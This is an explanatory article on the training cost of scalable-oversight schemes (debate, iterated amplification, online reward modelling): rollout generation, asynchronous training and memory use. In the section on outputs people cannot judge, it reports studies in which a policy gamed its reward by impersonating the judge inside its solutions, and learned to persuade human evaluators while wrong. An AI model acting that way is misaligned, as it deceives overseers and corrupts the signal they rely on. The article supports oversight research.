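# How training cost limits which AI oversight schemes can scale

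## Online training, and three schemes for supervising strong models

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge, fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces its own outputs, a scorer rates them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This works well where a program can do the scoring, for instance by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, but less well where nobody can easily tell whether an output is good.

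Researchers have proposed *oversight schemes*, procedures that produce a training signal for a model whose work people cannot judge directly. Debate, iterated amplification and online reward modelling are three such schemes, and each adds work to a training loop that is already expensive to run.

### The training loop

Each training step starts with a batch of *B* prompts. The *policy* (the model being trained) writes *G* complete outputs, called *rollouts*, for each prompt, where *G* is the *group size*. One step therefore yields *B* × *G* rollouts. A rollout may be a stretch of reasoning that ends in an answer, or a long exchange in which the policy calls tools and reads their output (surveyed in Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*).

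The output's score may then come from an automatic check, which gives a *verifiable reward*, or from a *reward model*, a network trained on preferences to give outputs a number. Alternatively, a *judge*, human or machine, may read the output and give a verdict.

The group matters because a raw score says little by itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

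$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of rollout *i*, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result is the rollout's *advantage*. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 rollouts pass a test and score 1 while the rest score 0, the passing ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the failing ones about −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, even though generating it took just as much compute. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an alternative algorithm, estimates the advantage with a *value model*, a second network that predicts the expected reward, so its training loop includes an extra model even without an oversight scheme.

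After the optimiser has updated the weights, the trainer copies them to the machines that generate rollouts. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system in which the trainer sends about 260 GB after every step, and generation pauses for 15 to 18 seconds while it does. Transferring the data alone would take about 0.7 seconds per receiving machine. Gathering the weights from many processors, converting their format and loading them takes up the rest of the pause.

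*Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a model that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, illustrates the scale. Each update used 128 prompts with up to 16 rollouts each, or up to 2,048 rollouts in total. The policy generated 20 candidates per prompt to allow for invalid ones. A full run of 1,000 updates used 512 GPUs for about five days, half for training and half for generating rollouts. That is about 61,440 GPU-hours for some two million rollouts, or a little under two GPU-minutes per rollout, including both training and generation.

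The policy generated all two million of those rollouts during the run. A pretraining corpus stays valid as the model changes because its text does not depend on the model, but rollouts become outdated as the policy changes. Each update estimates how a shift in the policy's probabilities would change the expected score of the outputs it currently generates. Old rollouts show mistakes that the policy may no longer make and miss the ones it has since picked up. The trainer can correct for some of this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, but the correction becomes less reliable as the two policies diverge. The policy therefore learns from outputs of its current version or a very recent one, which is called *online training*.

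Many systems keep generating rollouts while the trainer works, which keeps the machines busy but means that the rollouts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. The Qwen-CUA run capped this lag at four updates. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, varied only the permitted lag on a model with eight billion parameters. Larger lags slowed early learning, and a lag of eight slowed it most. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, studied when training collapses, with an abrupt and severe drop in reward. In their runs on models of one and three billion parameters, the largest safe learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between weight transfers. A developer who doubles that interval should therefore expect to halve the learning rate, which usually means that training takes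 more updates.

### What a run costs

Gholipour and colleagues write the total time of a run as a sum over its steps:

$$T_{\text{total}} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \left( T_{\text{generate}} + T_{\text{score}} + T_{\text{update}} + T_{\text{transfer}} \right)$$

Generation is usually the largest of the four terms. The terms add up exactly to the total time when each phase waits for the previous one to finish. Systems that overlap the phases finish sooner than the sum, but the machines still do the work in every term, so GPU-hours are often a better measure than elapsed time.

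The number of steps, *N*, is easy to overlook. It depends on how much the policy learns from each step, which depends on which rollouts the trainer uses and how well the scorer scores them. An oversight scheme can therefore make each step more expensive, make the run need more steps, or do both, in which case the two effects multiply. A scheme that makes each step one and a half times as expensive and needs twice as many steps triples the cost of the run. Debate seems to do both. It adds a critique to each solution, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that it also took longer to reach its best accuracy.

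Li and colleagues used a system that overlaps generation with training, and discarded some of the stalest rollouts. Although this wasted the compute spent generating them, the system matched the accuracy of strictly step-by-step training with 47.1% less GPU time.

For this reason, Gholipour and colleagues measure efficiency as the cost of first reaching a chosen level of quality. By that definition, a cheap method that never reaches the target is not efficient. This matters for oversight because the cheapest way to score a hard task is to use a weak scorer, and a policy trained with a weak scorer may never reach the target, however long the run lasts.

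### Outputs that people cannot judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are ones a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well. In a third group, even an answer with an explanation may contain a flaw too subtle for the reader to find. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) lists economic policy and the security of a large computer network among the tasks "beyond human scale". A person might eventually judge a policy by years of economic growth, but that is too long to wait for a reward during training.

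AI safety research itself contains such tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses work that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. A judge's random errors tend to average out over thousands of rollouts, but systematic errors do not, and reinforcement learning is good at finding them.

*Reward hacking* is the name for what happens then: the policy raises its reward by exploiting the scorer's errors without doing the task any better. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it with two functions. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true worth of output *y* for prompt *x*, which nobody observes, and let $\tilde r(x,y)$ be the score that training uses. The gap between them is

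$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y).$$

Reward hacking occurs when optimisation moves the policy towards outputs with high $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ falls. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Later the policy reaches kinds of output that were rare in the scorer's training data, where the score is a less reliable guide to $r^*$ and can depend mostly on surface features such as length or an authoritative tone. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

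Every common source of reward has flaws. A reward model combines many people's preferences into one number, and an AI judge has its own blind spots. Verifiable rewards are more reliable, but a checker that tests only the final answer will reward a lucky guess that follows made-up reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues observed the process directly by training a policy on mathematics problems with known answers, which they hid from the judge, a weaker language model. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy had learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in comments within its solutions, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time.

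Human evaluators can be exploited in the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on human preferences usually supplies the score. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a policy that learned to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong, and attributes this to an imperfect reward. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. These results suggest that neither approval nor correctness is a reliable stand-in for the other.

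Paying for more verdicts of the same kind does not fix this. The schemes below try to change the scorer's input or its knowledge. Researchers often call such work *scalable oversight*. It remains mostly research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production. Evidence about their cost therefore comes from experiments and from ordinary training runs with similar loops.

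### Debate, iterated amplification and online reward modelling

**Debate** sets two players against each other before a judge. In the version of Irving and colleagues, each player states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a human picks the winner. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Debates can stay short because the players follow a single line of argument. If one recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali, the judge may only have to settle whether a passport can arrive in time. Kenton and colleagues used a simpler form, in which a generator writes a solution, a *critic* argues that it is wrong, and a judge model that stays fixed during training gives the verdict. One policy plays both generator and critic, and the only text it produces beyond the solution is the critique, plus a rebuttal in longer versions. After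 training, the policy can answer without a debate.

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to quickly checking a finished answer can supervise problems in the class NP. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, it can supervise any problem in PSPACE, a class that theorists believe is far larger than NP and that includes perfect play in many board games. Real players are not perfect, and the result does not show how much training they would need.

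**Iterated amplification** builds answers to hard questions out of answers to easier ones. A person breaks a question into a series of *k* subquestions, copies of the current policy answer them, and the person combines the results. The policy then learns to produce the combined answer directly, a form of *distillation* (training one model to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger system). This makes it a better assistant for the next round of harder questions. To reduce the person's work, a second model learns to imitate how they split questions and combine answers, and this imitator produces most of the training data. Each training question requires *k* subquestions, *k* subanswers and a final answer, from two models that both keep learning. In the basic scheme, nobody grades the policy because the combined answer is the training target. Christiano and colleagues expected that many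 important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the combined answers and training the policy on that.

**Online reward modelling** uses an ordinary reward model but keeps training it. In the usual offline arrangement, developers collect preferences between outputs of the starting policy, fit a reward model once and train the policy against it from then on. In a periodic arrangement, they collect new preferences and refit the reward model at intervals. In the online version described in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), the reward model and the policy both change after every batch. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, a rater chooses between two of the 16, the reward model learns from the choice, and the policy learns from the reward model. The rater, which in their experiments was a larger model simulating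 human choices, makes only 64 choices per batch of 1,024 responses. The loop requires little extra text, and its main addition is a second model that also needs updates.

The three schemes address different weaknesses. Online reward modelling corrects a scorer that has fallen behind the policy, but it does not help a rater who cannot tell good work from bad. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely to keep working as models improve, because it uses the policy's own ability to help the judge. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about debate on questions that depend on weighing many pieces of evidence with shared sources of error, and they think existing protocols have no good solution to this problem.

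The cost of each scheme depends on how many extra tokens, models and verdicts it needs. Extra tokens lengthen the generation phase, and the update as well if the policy trains on them. Each extra model takes up memory, and one that learns also needs its own updates, with new weights sent wherever it generates text. A judge that reads every rollout in a run the size of Qwen-CUA's would give up to 2,048 verdicts per step, and about two million over the whole run.

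## Why generating samples takes most of the time

Generation takes long because a model writes each rollout one token at a time, and a simple training system waits for the longest rollout in the batch. Engineers have removed much of the waiting but have made less progress on speeding up a single rollout.

### One token at a time

Each token that a language model generates depends on all the tokens before it, so the model has to generate them one at a time. For every new token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and it does little arithmetic with them. The speed of generation, or *decoding*, therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can fetch data. Reading a prompt (*prefill*) is much faster because all the tokens are already available and the model can process them in parallel. The training update can also process tokens in parallel,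 since the rollouts are complete by then.

For example, a model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 64 GB. A processor that reads 3.2 TB per second needs 20 milliseconds to read all the weights, which it must do for each token, so it can add at most 50 tokens per second to a single rollout. A rollout of 30,000 tokens therefore takes at least ten minutes, no matter how fast the processor does arithmetic.

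A machine can write many rollouts at once, because one pass through the weights can add a token to each. This raises the total output, but no single rollout finishes sooner. Memory also limits how many rollouts the machine can write at once. The model stores intermediate results for every token so far in a *KV cache*, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step, and this cache grows with the text. *WAR* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the cache for one long request can reach tens of gigabytes. When memory runs short, the machine must handle fewer rollouts at a time, or drop one rollout's cache and rebuild it later.

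Some techniques speed up a single rollout. Developers can split the model across several processors that each fetch a share of the weights, although the processors then have to exchange results for every token. In *speculative decoding*, a fast procedure guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks all the guesses in one pass. Xu and colleagues took their guesses from earlier rollouts, which often contain similar passages, and raised throughput 1.4-fold on lightly loaded machines. On busy machines, checking the guesses can take more time than it saves, so they instead sent requests to machines that already held the relevant cache, for a gain of up to 1.6-fold. Both methods keep training synchronous, so the policy still learns only from fresh rollouts.

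### Waiting for the longest rollout

In a synchronous system, the update starts only when the whole batch is ready. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, describe a training system that the Chinese company Meituan uses for its own models. Leaving aside how the system divides rollouts among machines, their expression for decoding time is

$$T_{\text{decode}} = \tau \cdot \max_i L_i$$

where $L_i$ is the length of rollout *i* in tokens and $\tau$ is the time per token. The average length does not appear. If every rollout starts at once, the fraction of decoding time that an average rollout's place in the batch stands empty is

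$$\frac{\max_i L_i - \bar{L}}{\max_i L_i}.$$

In the synchronous runs that Hu and colleagues logged, this fraction was about 74% at step 20 and 88.5% at step 100, when the longest rollout was 30,720 tokens and the mean was 3,536. These figures overstate what a better system could recover, because a machine with one rollout left is still working, though very inefficiently, and the rest of the training step takes time too.

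Some systems discard the slowest rollouts. Hu and colleagues argue that this removes the most useful training data. Prompts that the policy solved in 4 to 11 of 16 attempts had the most varied scores, which provided the most training signal for GRPO, and their rollouts were also longer than average.

Agents that use tools make the problem worse, because a rollout may have to wait for a test to finish or a web page to load, in addition to the time it spends generating tokens. Adding machines does not help at the end of a step, when most of the existing ones are already idle.

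### How large the share is

Gholipour and colleagues collected earlier measurements of synchronous training, in which generation took about 70%, 85% and, with long outputs, over 90% of the time for each step. Citing earlier papers, Hu and colleagues give 50 to 80%, and Tian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ReFlow*, give around 80%.

In the survey team's own test, generating samples took a smaller share of the time, at 49%, or 58% with long reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 processors using GRPO and averaged over the first 60 steps. To get realistic prompt and output lengths, they replayed a week of Microsoft Azure traffic recorded in October 2024. For the 58% figure, they kept the same prompts and lengthened the outputs to imitate extended reasoning.

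Output length explains much of the spread. In the first test, generation took 0.96 times as long as the other three phases combined. With longer outputs it took 1.38 times as long, even though the update also had more tokens to process. Generation's share also depends on how long the other phases take, so a slow scorer lowers it without making generation any faster. The first 60 steps may understate generation's share over a whole run, because reasoning models tend to write more as training goes on. For a policy that reasons at length, 70% or more seems a better guess for that share than 50%.

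### Ways to keep the machines busy

The simplest form of asynchronous training runs generation and training at the same time. The update then adds no time of its own, but each batch still takes as long as its longest rollout. In one asynchronous system that Tian and colleagues tested on 32 GPUs, the training machines were idle 55.8% of the time.

To do better, the trainer has to proceed before the slowest rollouts finish. One way is to pause all unfinished rollouts, train on the finished ones, load the new weights and then resume the paused ones. A paused rollout therefore starts under one policy and continues under another. Its cache also comes from the old weights, so many systems rebuild the cache after every update, which takes a lot of compute for long texts.

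The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes a variant in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network. The same machines take turns at generating and training, so nobody has to decide in advance how many to assign to each. The system works as follows:

1. It keeps a set number of rollouts in progress. When enough have finished to make room for a new group, it starts one, whichever groups the finished rollouts belonged to.
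2. Once it has enough rollouts for an update, it halts generation at the next token.
3. It trains, loads the new weights and resumes the unfinished rollouts with their saved caches.

Reusing the caches saves the computation needed to rebuild them but leaves a mismatch between the old cache and the new weights. DeepSeek had tried coarser rules for starting new work. Adding a full batch after each update made the training metrics swing severely, and waiting for a complete group to finish meant that slow rollouts held up the system. The company reports a substantial gain in efficiency but gives no figure.

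DORA avoids mixed rollouts by running several versions of the policy at once. It assigns each prompt to one version at the start, and that version generates the whole rollout. The system starts more prompts than the trainer needs and trains as soon as enough rollouts have finished. Unfinished rollouts continue under their old version while other machines load the new one. As the old version runs out of work, a scheduler moves its remaining rollouts, along with their caches, onto fewer machines and gives the freed machines to the newest version. The developer sets a maximum number of versions, and the system cannot drop the oldest until all its rollouts have finished. Without the scheduler, generation for a model with 560 billion parameters took 2.3 times as long as in synchronous training.

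In training a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, DORA with the scheduler processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training and 1.11 times as many as a system that interrupts and resumes. In production on 4,096 processors, generation alone ran 3.6 times faster on mathematics and tool use, and up to 6.2 times faster on agent tasks.

Tian and colleagues instead reduce the need for new rollouts. Their system, ReFlow, can fill up to half of each training batch with rollouts the trainer has already used, at half the usual weight. This cut the training machines' idle time from 55.8% to 15.5%. On single-turn mathematics, throughput was 1.19 to 2.06 times that of the systems they compared it with. That measure counts every token the trainer processes, including repeated ones, so it overstates the benefit of reusing rollouts. ReFlow also reached similar rewards in less elapsed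 time, which is better evidence that it speeds up training.

Gholipour and colleagues stress that speedups like these depend heavily on what the researchers measured and what they compared it with. DORA achieves speedups of up to 8.2-fold for generation alone and 2.12-fold for the whole loop, or 2.6-fold for the whole loop when compared with a different synchronous system. In these experiments, a whole-loop speedup of about twofold is near the top of the range.

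### The price of stale rollouts

All of these asynchronous methods train on partly stale rollouts. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps of asynchronous training on a 30-billion-parameter model. GRPO trained stably once they ignored every token whose probability had changed too much between the policy that generated it and the policy being trained.

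They also replaced the groups with a single rollout per prompt. GRPO cannot use any rollout in a group until the slowest one finishes, so the ones that finish early go stale. With one rollout per prompt, each is ready for training as soon as it ends. This raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 93.5% to 97.3%, and on a software engineering benchmark from 27.0% to 29.8%. Z.ai used the method to train its GLM-5.2 model. However, without a group to compare each rollout against, the trainer needs a value model.

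Hu and colleagues are less worried about staleness. In their logs, 58.9% of fresh rollouts were correct, against 55.6% of those one version old. They attribute the gap to hard problems, which take longer and so more often produce stale rollouts. The gap nearly vanished when they compared problems of similar difficulty. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because they measured difficulty by pass rate, and grouping problems with similar pass rates leaves little room for a gap in correctness. Their reward curves are more convincing. Over 100 steps, DORA with a maximum lag of three versions kept pace with synchronous training, while interrupting and resuming, with the same limit, ended with a lower reward.

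Asynchronous training can also skew the data towards short rollouts, because these finish first and fill the early batches. DeepSeek limits how many rollouts each dataset can have in progress, can discard some of the early short ones, and excludes very stale tokens from the update.

Gholipour and colleagues found no study that establishes how quality falls as lag increases for any type of task. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. It is not known whether a policy that learns from a fallible judge tolerates the same lag.

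### Adding turns to a batch

A critique or rebuttal adds tokens to generate, and it cannot start until the previous turn is finished, because it responds to the text of that turn.

When DeepSeek trains teams of agents, it estimates how long a team's work would take with unlimited machines. It draws the work as a graph, with arrows from each piece of work to whatever must wait for it, and assigns each piece a time based on its tokens and tool calls. The estimate is the total time along the longest chain, and training penalises long chains. By this measure, three independent critiques of one solution take only as long as the longest of them, while a critique, a rebuttal and a reply to the rebuttal take as long as all three together.

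A batch from the DORA experiments shows the difference. It has 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 rollouts, with a mean length of 2,400 tokens and a maximum of about 30,000. Suppose the machines can hold all the rollouts at once and each token takes 20 milliseconds. Suppose also that every solution gets a critique and every critique gets a rebuttal, each averaging 600 tokens, a quarter of the mean solution length. The time for the whole batch then depends on whether the longest solution's critique and rebuttal are of average length or a quarter as long as that solution, about 7,500 tokens each.

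| Turns in each rollout | Tokens in the batch | Time if the longest solution draws average replies | Time if it draws long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 19.7 million | 10.0 minutes | 10.0 minutes |
| Solution and critique | 24.6 million | 10.2 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Solution, critique and rebuttal | 29.5 million | 10.4 minutes | 15.0 minutes |

The two extra turns add 50% to the tokens but between 4% and 50% to the waiting time. The increase can be as low as 4% because most debates finish long before the longest solution does, so their extra turns fill places in the batch that would otherwise be empty. This is possible only if each critique starts as soon as its solution is ready. If the system finishes all the solutions before it starts any critique, and all the critiques before any rebuttal, each round takes as long as its longest text. One critique and one rebuttal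 of 7,500 tokens, anywhere in the batch, are then enough to make the whole batch take 15 minutes.

Doubling the number of machines would let the developer run twice as many debates at once, but the longest would still take nearly 15 minutes because its 45,000 tokens have to be generated in order. Spreading the same debates over more machines would leave fewer rollouts on each, which might make each token slightly faster.

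With asynchronous training, the trainer doesn't wait for slow rollouts, but those rollouts come from an older version of the policy. If the trainer updates the policy every five minutes, a ten-minute rollout is two versions old when it finishes and a fifteen-minute debate is three versions old, which is already the limit in the DORA experiments. The debate's extra turns also can't use hardware that would otherwise sit idle, because an efficient system would have filled that capacity with other rollouts. The more efficient the system, the closer a debate's share of the compute comes to its share of the tokens.

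Generating 50% more tokens makes a step take about 25% longer if generation accounts for 49% of the step's time, and 45% longer if it accounts for 90%. If the policy also trains on the critiques and rebuttals, the increase approaches 50% in both cases. These figures assume that the system processes text shared by several rollouts only once. Debates with a common opening would share a lot of text. In a small test in *RLHFless* (Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026), reprocessing shared text took up about 22% of GPU time.

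A developer can at least limit the wait by capping each critique and rebuttal at 1,000 tokens. The longest debate in the example would then have at most 32,000 tokens and take up to 10.7 minutes. The average debate, at 600 tokens per reply, would still need almost as much compute as before.

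## Holding several models in memory at once

Unlike extra turns, which add time, extra models add to the memory that training needs. A model being trained takes up about eight times as much memory as one that is only run. Engineers have spent the past few years removing models from the training loop, but oversight schemes tend to add some of them back.

### The four-model design

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing RLHF Training for Large Language Models with Stage Fusion*, describe the loop that was typical of RLHF at the time. It used PPO and held four language models:

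- The policy writes the rollouts and learns from them.
- The value model predicts the expected reward at each token, which gives the policy finer feedback than one score for the whole rollout. It starts as a copy of the reward model and learns alongside the policy.
- The reward model scores each finished rollout. It is a *frozen model*, one that runs during training but gets no updates.
- The reference copy is the policy as it was before reinforcement learning began, also frozen. The trainer compares the probabilities that the two assign to each token and penalises the policy for drifting too far, which helps to keep it from writing nonsense that happens to score well.

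*REAL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes six jobs in each training step. The policy generates responses, the other three models each process them once, and then the policy and the value model are each updated.

A frozen model needs only its weights, usually at two bytes each. A model that learns needs much more. *ZeRO* (2019), the usual source for the figure, counts 2 bytes per parameter for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the state of Adam, the most common optimiser. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this count and divides the 12 bytes into 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the two running statistics that Adam keeps on each parameter. The total is therefore

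$$M = 16\,P_{\text{learning}} + 2\,P_{\text{frozen}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters of each kind. With 70 billion parameters, a model that learns takes 1,120 GB and a frozen one takes 140 GB. Two of each come to 2,520 GB, which fills 32 GPUs of 80 GB before the system has any working memory for KV caches or for the intermediate results of the update.

The memory total varies a little between systems. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) stored gradients at four bytes instead of two, which brings each model being trained to 18 bytes per parameter and the four models together to 2,800 GB. A system that generates on separate machines also needs a second copy of the policy's weights there, which takes another 140 GB.

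GRPO removes the value model, which saves 1,120 GB, and the remaining 1,400 GB fit on 18 GPUs. But the policy has to generate a group of rollouts for every prompt. ReMax also has no value model, and Sheng and colleagues note that it needs an extra generation pass. Both algorithms therefore lengthen the generation phase, which already takes the most time.

Developers can save more memory on tasks with a verifiable reward, which need no reward model. Some also drop the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, so they don't need that copy either. Training a 70-billion-parameter policy alone takes 1,120 GB, less than half of what the original design needed.

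The scoring models can also be larger than the policy. In one test, Sheng and colleagues paired a policy and reference copy of 13 billion parameters each with a value model and reward model of 70 billion each, because they expected larger scorers to produce better alignment. By the formula above, the four models took up 1,494 GB, and the two scorers accounted for 84% of it. Oversight research usually assumes instead that the scorer is weaker than the policy. A frozen judge with seven billion parameters would add only 14 GB, or about 1%, to a run with a 70-billion-parameter policy.

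### Where to put the models

The four models do not all run at the same time, so a developer has to decide which machines should hold which model. Several systems from 2024 placed the models in different ways.

OpenRLHF, an open-source training framework, originally gave each model its own machines. This lets models that do not depend on each other run at the same time, but each one sits idle while it waits for the others. DeepSpeed-Chat put all four models on the same machines and ran them in turn. This avoids the waiting but spreads each model across the whole cluster, so the machines spend more time exchanging data.

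Sheng and colleagues' HybridFlow searches for the fastest way to place the models on the available GPUs. On 16 to 64 GPUs, having the models share all the machines was fastest. For models of 13 billion parameters on 128 GPUs, putting them on separate machines was fastest, with 64 GPUs for the policy, 32 for the value model and 16 for each of the frozen models. The reported speedups range from 1.53-fold to 20.57-fold, but the highest comes from a comparison with a system that generated text without a KV cache. Compared with the version of OpenRLHF available at the time, the average speedup with PPO was 3.25-fold. Every response in these tests had 1,024 tokens, so the results leave out the long wait for the slowest rollout.

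Mei and colleagues went further and moved models between machines within each step, so that each of the six jobs ran on a number of GPUs that suited it. Only the weights move, so moving a 70-billion-parameter model means sending 140 GB instead of the 1,120 GB needed to send the gradients and optimiser state as well. Their system ran up to 3.58 times as fast as earlier ones, and 54% faster on average than a plan based on standard rules of thumb.

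Zhong and colleagues overlapped the stages. Once only a few long rollouts remain, their system gathers these on a few machines and uses the others to run the reward model, value model and reference copy on the rollouts that have finished. It also combines the two updates. When a model's layers are spread over $N$ groups of machines and the data passes through in $M$ portions, as on an assembly line, each group is idle for a fraction

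$$\frac{N-1}{N-1+M}$$

of the time, or about half when $N$ and $M$ are similar. The system sends the policy's data through in one direction and the value model's in the other, so that each fills the other's gaps. Throughput rose by up to 3.7-fold. The second technique needs two models that learn at the same time, so a GRPO run with one policy cannot use it. A debate between two separately trained players could.

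These speedups cannot be multiplied together, because each team measured against older systems and the designs removed much of the same idle time. The designs are also partly out of date, since many current runs have only one or two models to place. The main remaining choice is where to generate and where to train.

*Architecture Foundation* (2026), part of OpenRLHF's documentation, recommends shared machines as the default wherever memory permits. The training software releases its memory while the policy generates, and the generation software releases its memory during training. The asynchronous mode has the highest throughput but cannot free memory this way, because generation and training run at the same time. OpenRLHF's main competitor is verl, the open-source release of HybridFlow. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRLHF*, timed both on eight GPUs with long reasoning outputs and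 found OpenRLHF 1.22 to 1.68 times as fast, depending on model size, a much smaller gap than those of 2024.

A newer option is to train and generate on the same GPU at the same time. This can work because generation leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic units unused, while training leaves most of its memory bandwidth unused. The obstacle is memory. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) gives the example of a model with eight billion parameters on four 24 GB GPUs, where the training state alone would take 30.5 GB per GPU, in line with the count of 16 bytes per parameter. The system therefore keeps that state in the host computer's ordinary memory and passes the weights through the GPU a few layers at a time. Training and generation together then peak at 23.5 GB per GPU. In tests on four GPUs with models of up to 14 billion parameters, the system processed 1.11 to 2.24 times as many tokens per second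 as the better of verl's two asynchronous modes.

CTRL keeps the frozen reference copy in host memory too, so the copy takes up almost no room on the GPU. This works because the reference copy only processes finished rollouts, and one pass through its layers can cover many of them. A reward model that takes in a rollout and returns a number could be kept in host memory the same way. This is harder with a judge that writes out its reasoning, because it needs every layer again for each token it generates.

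### What each oversight scheme adds

The same arithmetic applies to oversight schemes. The table assumes that every model has 70 billion parameters, only PPO uses a value model, and every reinforcement learning loop keeps a reference copy.

| Training loop | Models that learn | Frozen models | Memory | GPUs of 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, value model | Reward model, reference copy | 2,520 GB | 32 |
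| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reward model, reference copy | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Debate, shared weights | Policy | Judge, reference copy | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Debate, separate weights | Generator, critic | Judge, reference copy | 2,520 GB | 32 |
| Online reward modelling | Policy, reward model | Reference copy | 2,380 GB | 30 |
| Iterated amplification, basic form | Policy, imitator of the person | None | 2,240 GB | 28 |

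Two separately trained debaters need exactly as much memory as a policy with a value model, because the second debater replaces the value model and both debaters start from the same model, so they can share one reference copy. Developers were already doing training runs that needed this much memory in 2024, so memory alone does not rule out separate debaters. However, they need 1.8 times as much memory as a current GRPO run.

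Online reward modelling adds nearly as much memory, because training the reward model during the run raises its memory use from 140 GB to 1,120 GB. A smaller reward model would add proportionally less.

### One set of weights or two

Kenton and colleagues use one set of weights for both debaters. They warn that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, but separate weights would have doubled the memory the debaters needed.

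*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) provides some evidence for such interference outside debate. In models that learned to reason and use tools at the same time, training on one skill harmed the other, because reasoning tokens and tool-use tokens pulled the same weights in different directions. A generator and a critic differ at least as much as these two skills do, but both need to understand the task, and what one learns about it may help the other.

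Direct comparisons come mostly from teams of models that cooperate. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, trained a solver together with a verifier that could accept a solution or ask for another attempt. On six mathematics benchmarks, the average accuracy was:

| Size of each model | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | 62.3% | 60.7% |

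In a second task, where three agents searched for information, separate weights scored 0.2 points higher with smaller models and 1.3 points higher with larger ones. The differences across the two tasks are small and go in both directions, so there is little reason to keep a second set of weights in memory.

Separate weights also made training more fragile. Standard GRPO compares each agent's reward with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all rollouts in the group, even if that agent took part in only some of them. If the rollouts that involve agent $k$ have mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the average squared size of its gradient grows by a factor of about

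$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose 80% of all rollouts succeed, but only 20% of one agent's turns are in successful rollouts, because the other agents call it mainly when they are stuck. The factor is then 3.25, and the agent's updates are much too large. In the search task with separate seven-billion-parameter models, the team stopped calling the search agent, and average accuracy was 28.0%. When Feng and colleagues used each agent's own mean and standard deviation, average accuracy was 43.8%. A debate needs the same correction if one side usually wins. With pooled statistics, most of the winner's turns would get a positive advantage simply because it was the stronger side.

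Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, found a clearer advantage for separate training. They trained three kinds of team on mathematics and code, using models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with the roles either sharing one set of trainable weights or each having their own. Teams with separate weights learned faster in nearly every comparison and usually reached a higher peak. In a team where three solvers answered and a fourth role combined their answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 50.9% on mathematics with separate weights and 46.5% with shared ones. But several of the teams with separate weights got worse later in training, while most of those with shared weights remained stable until the runs ended.

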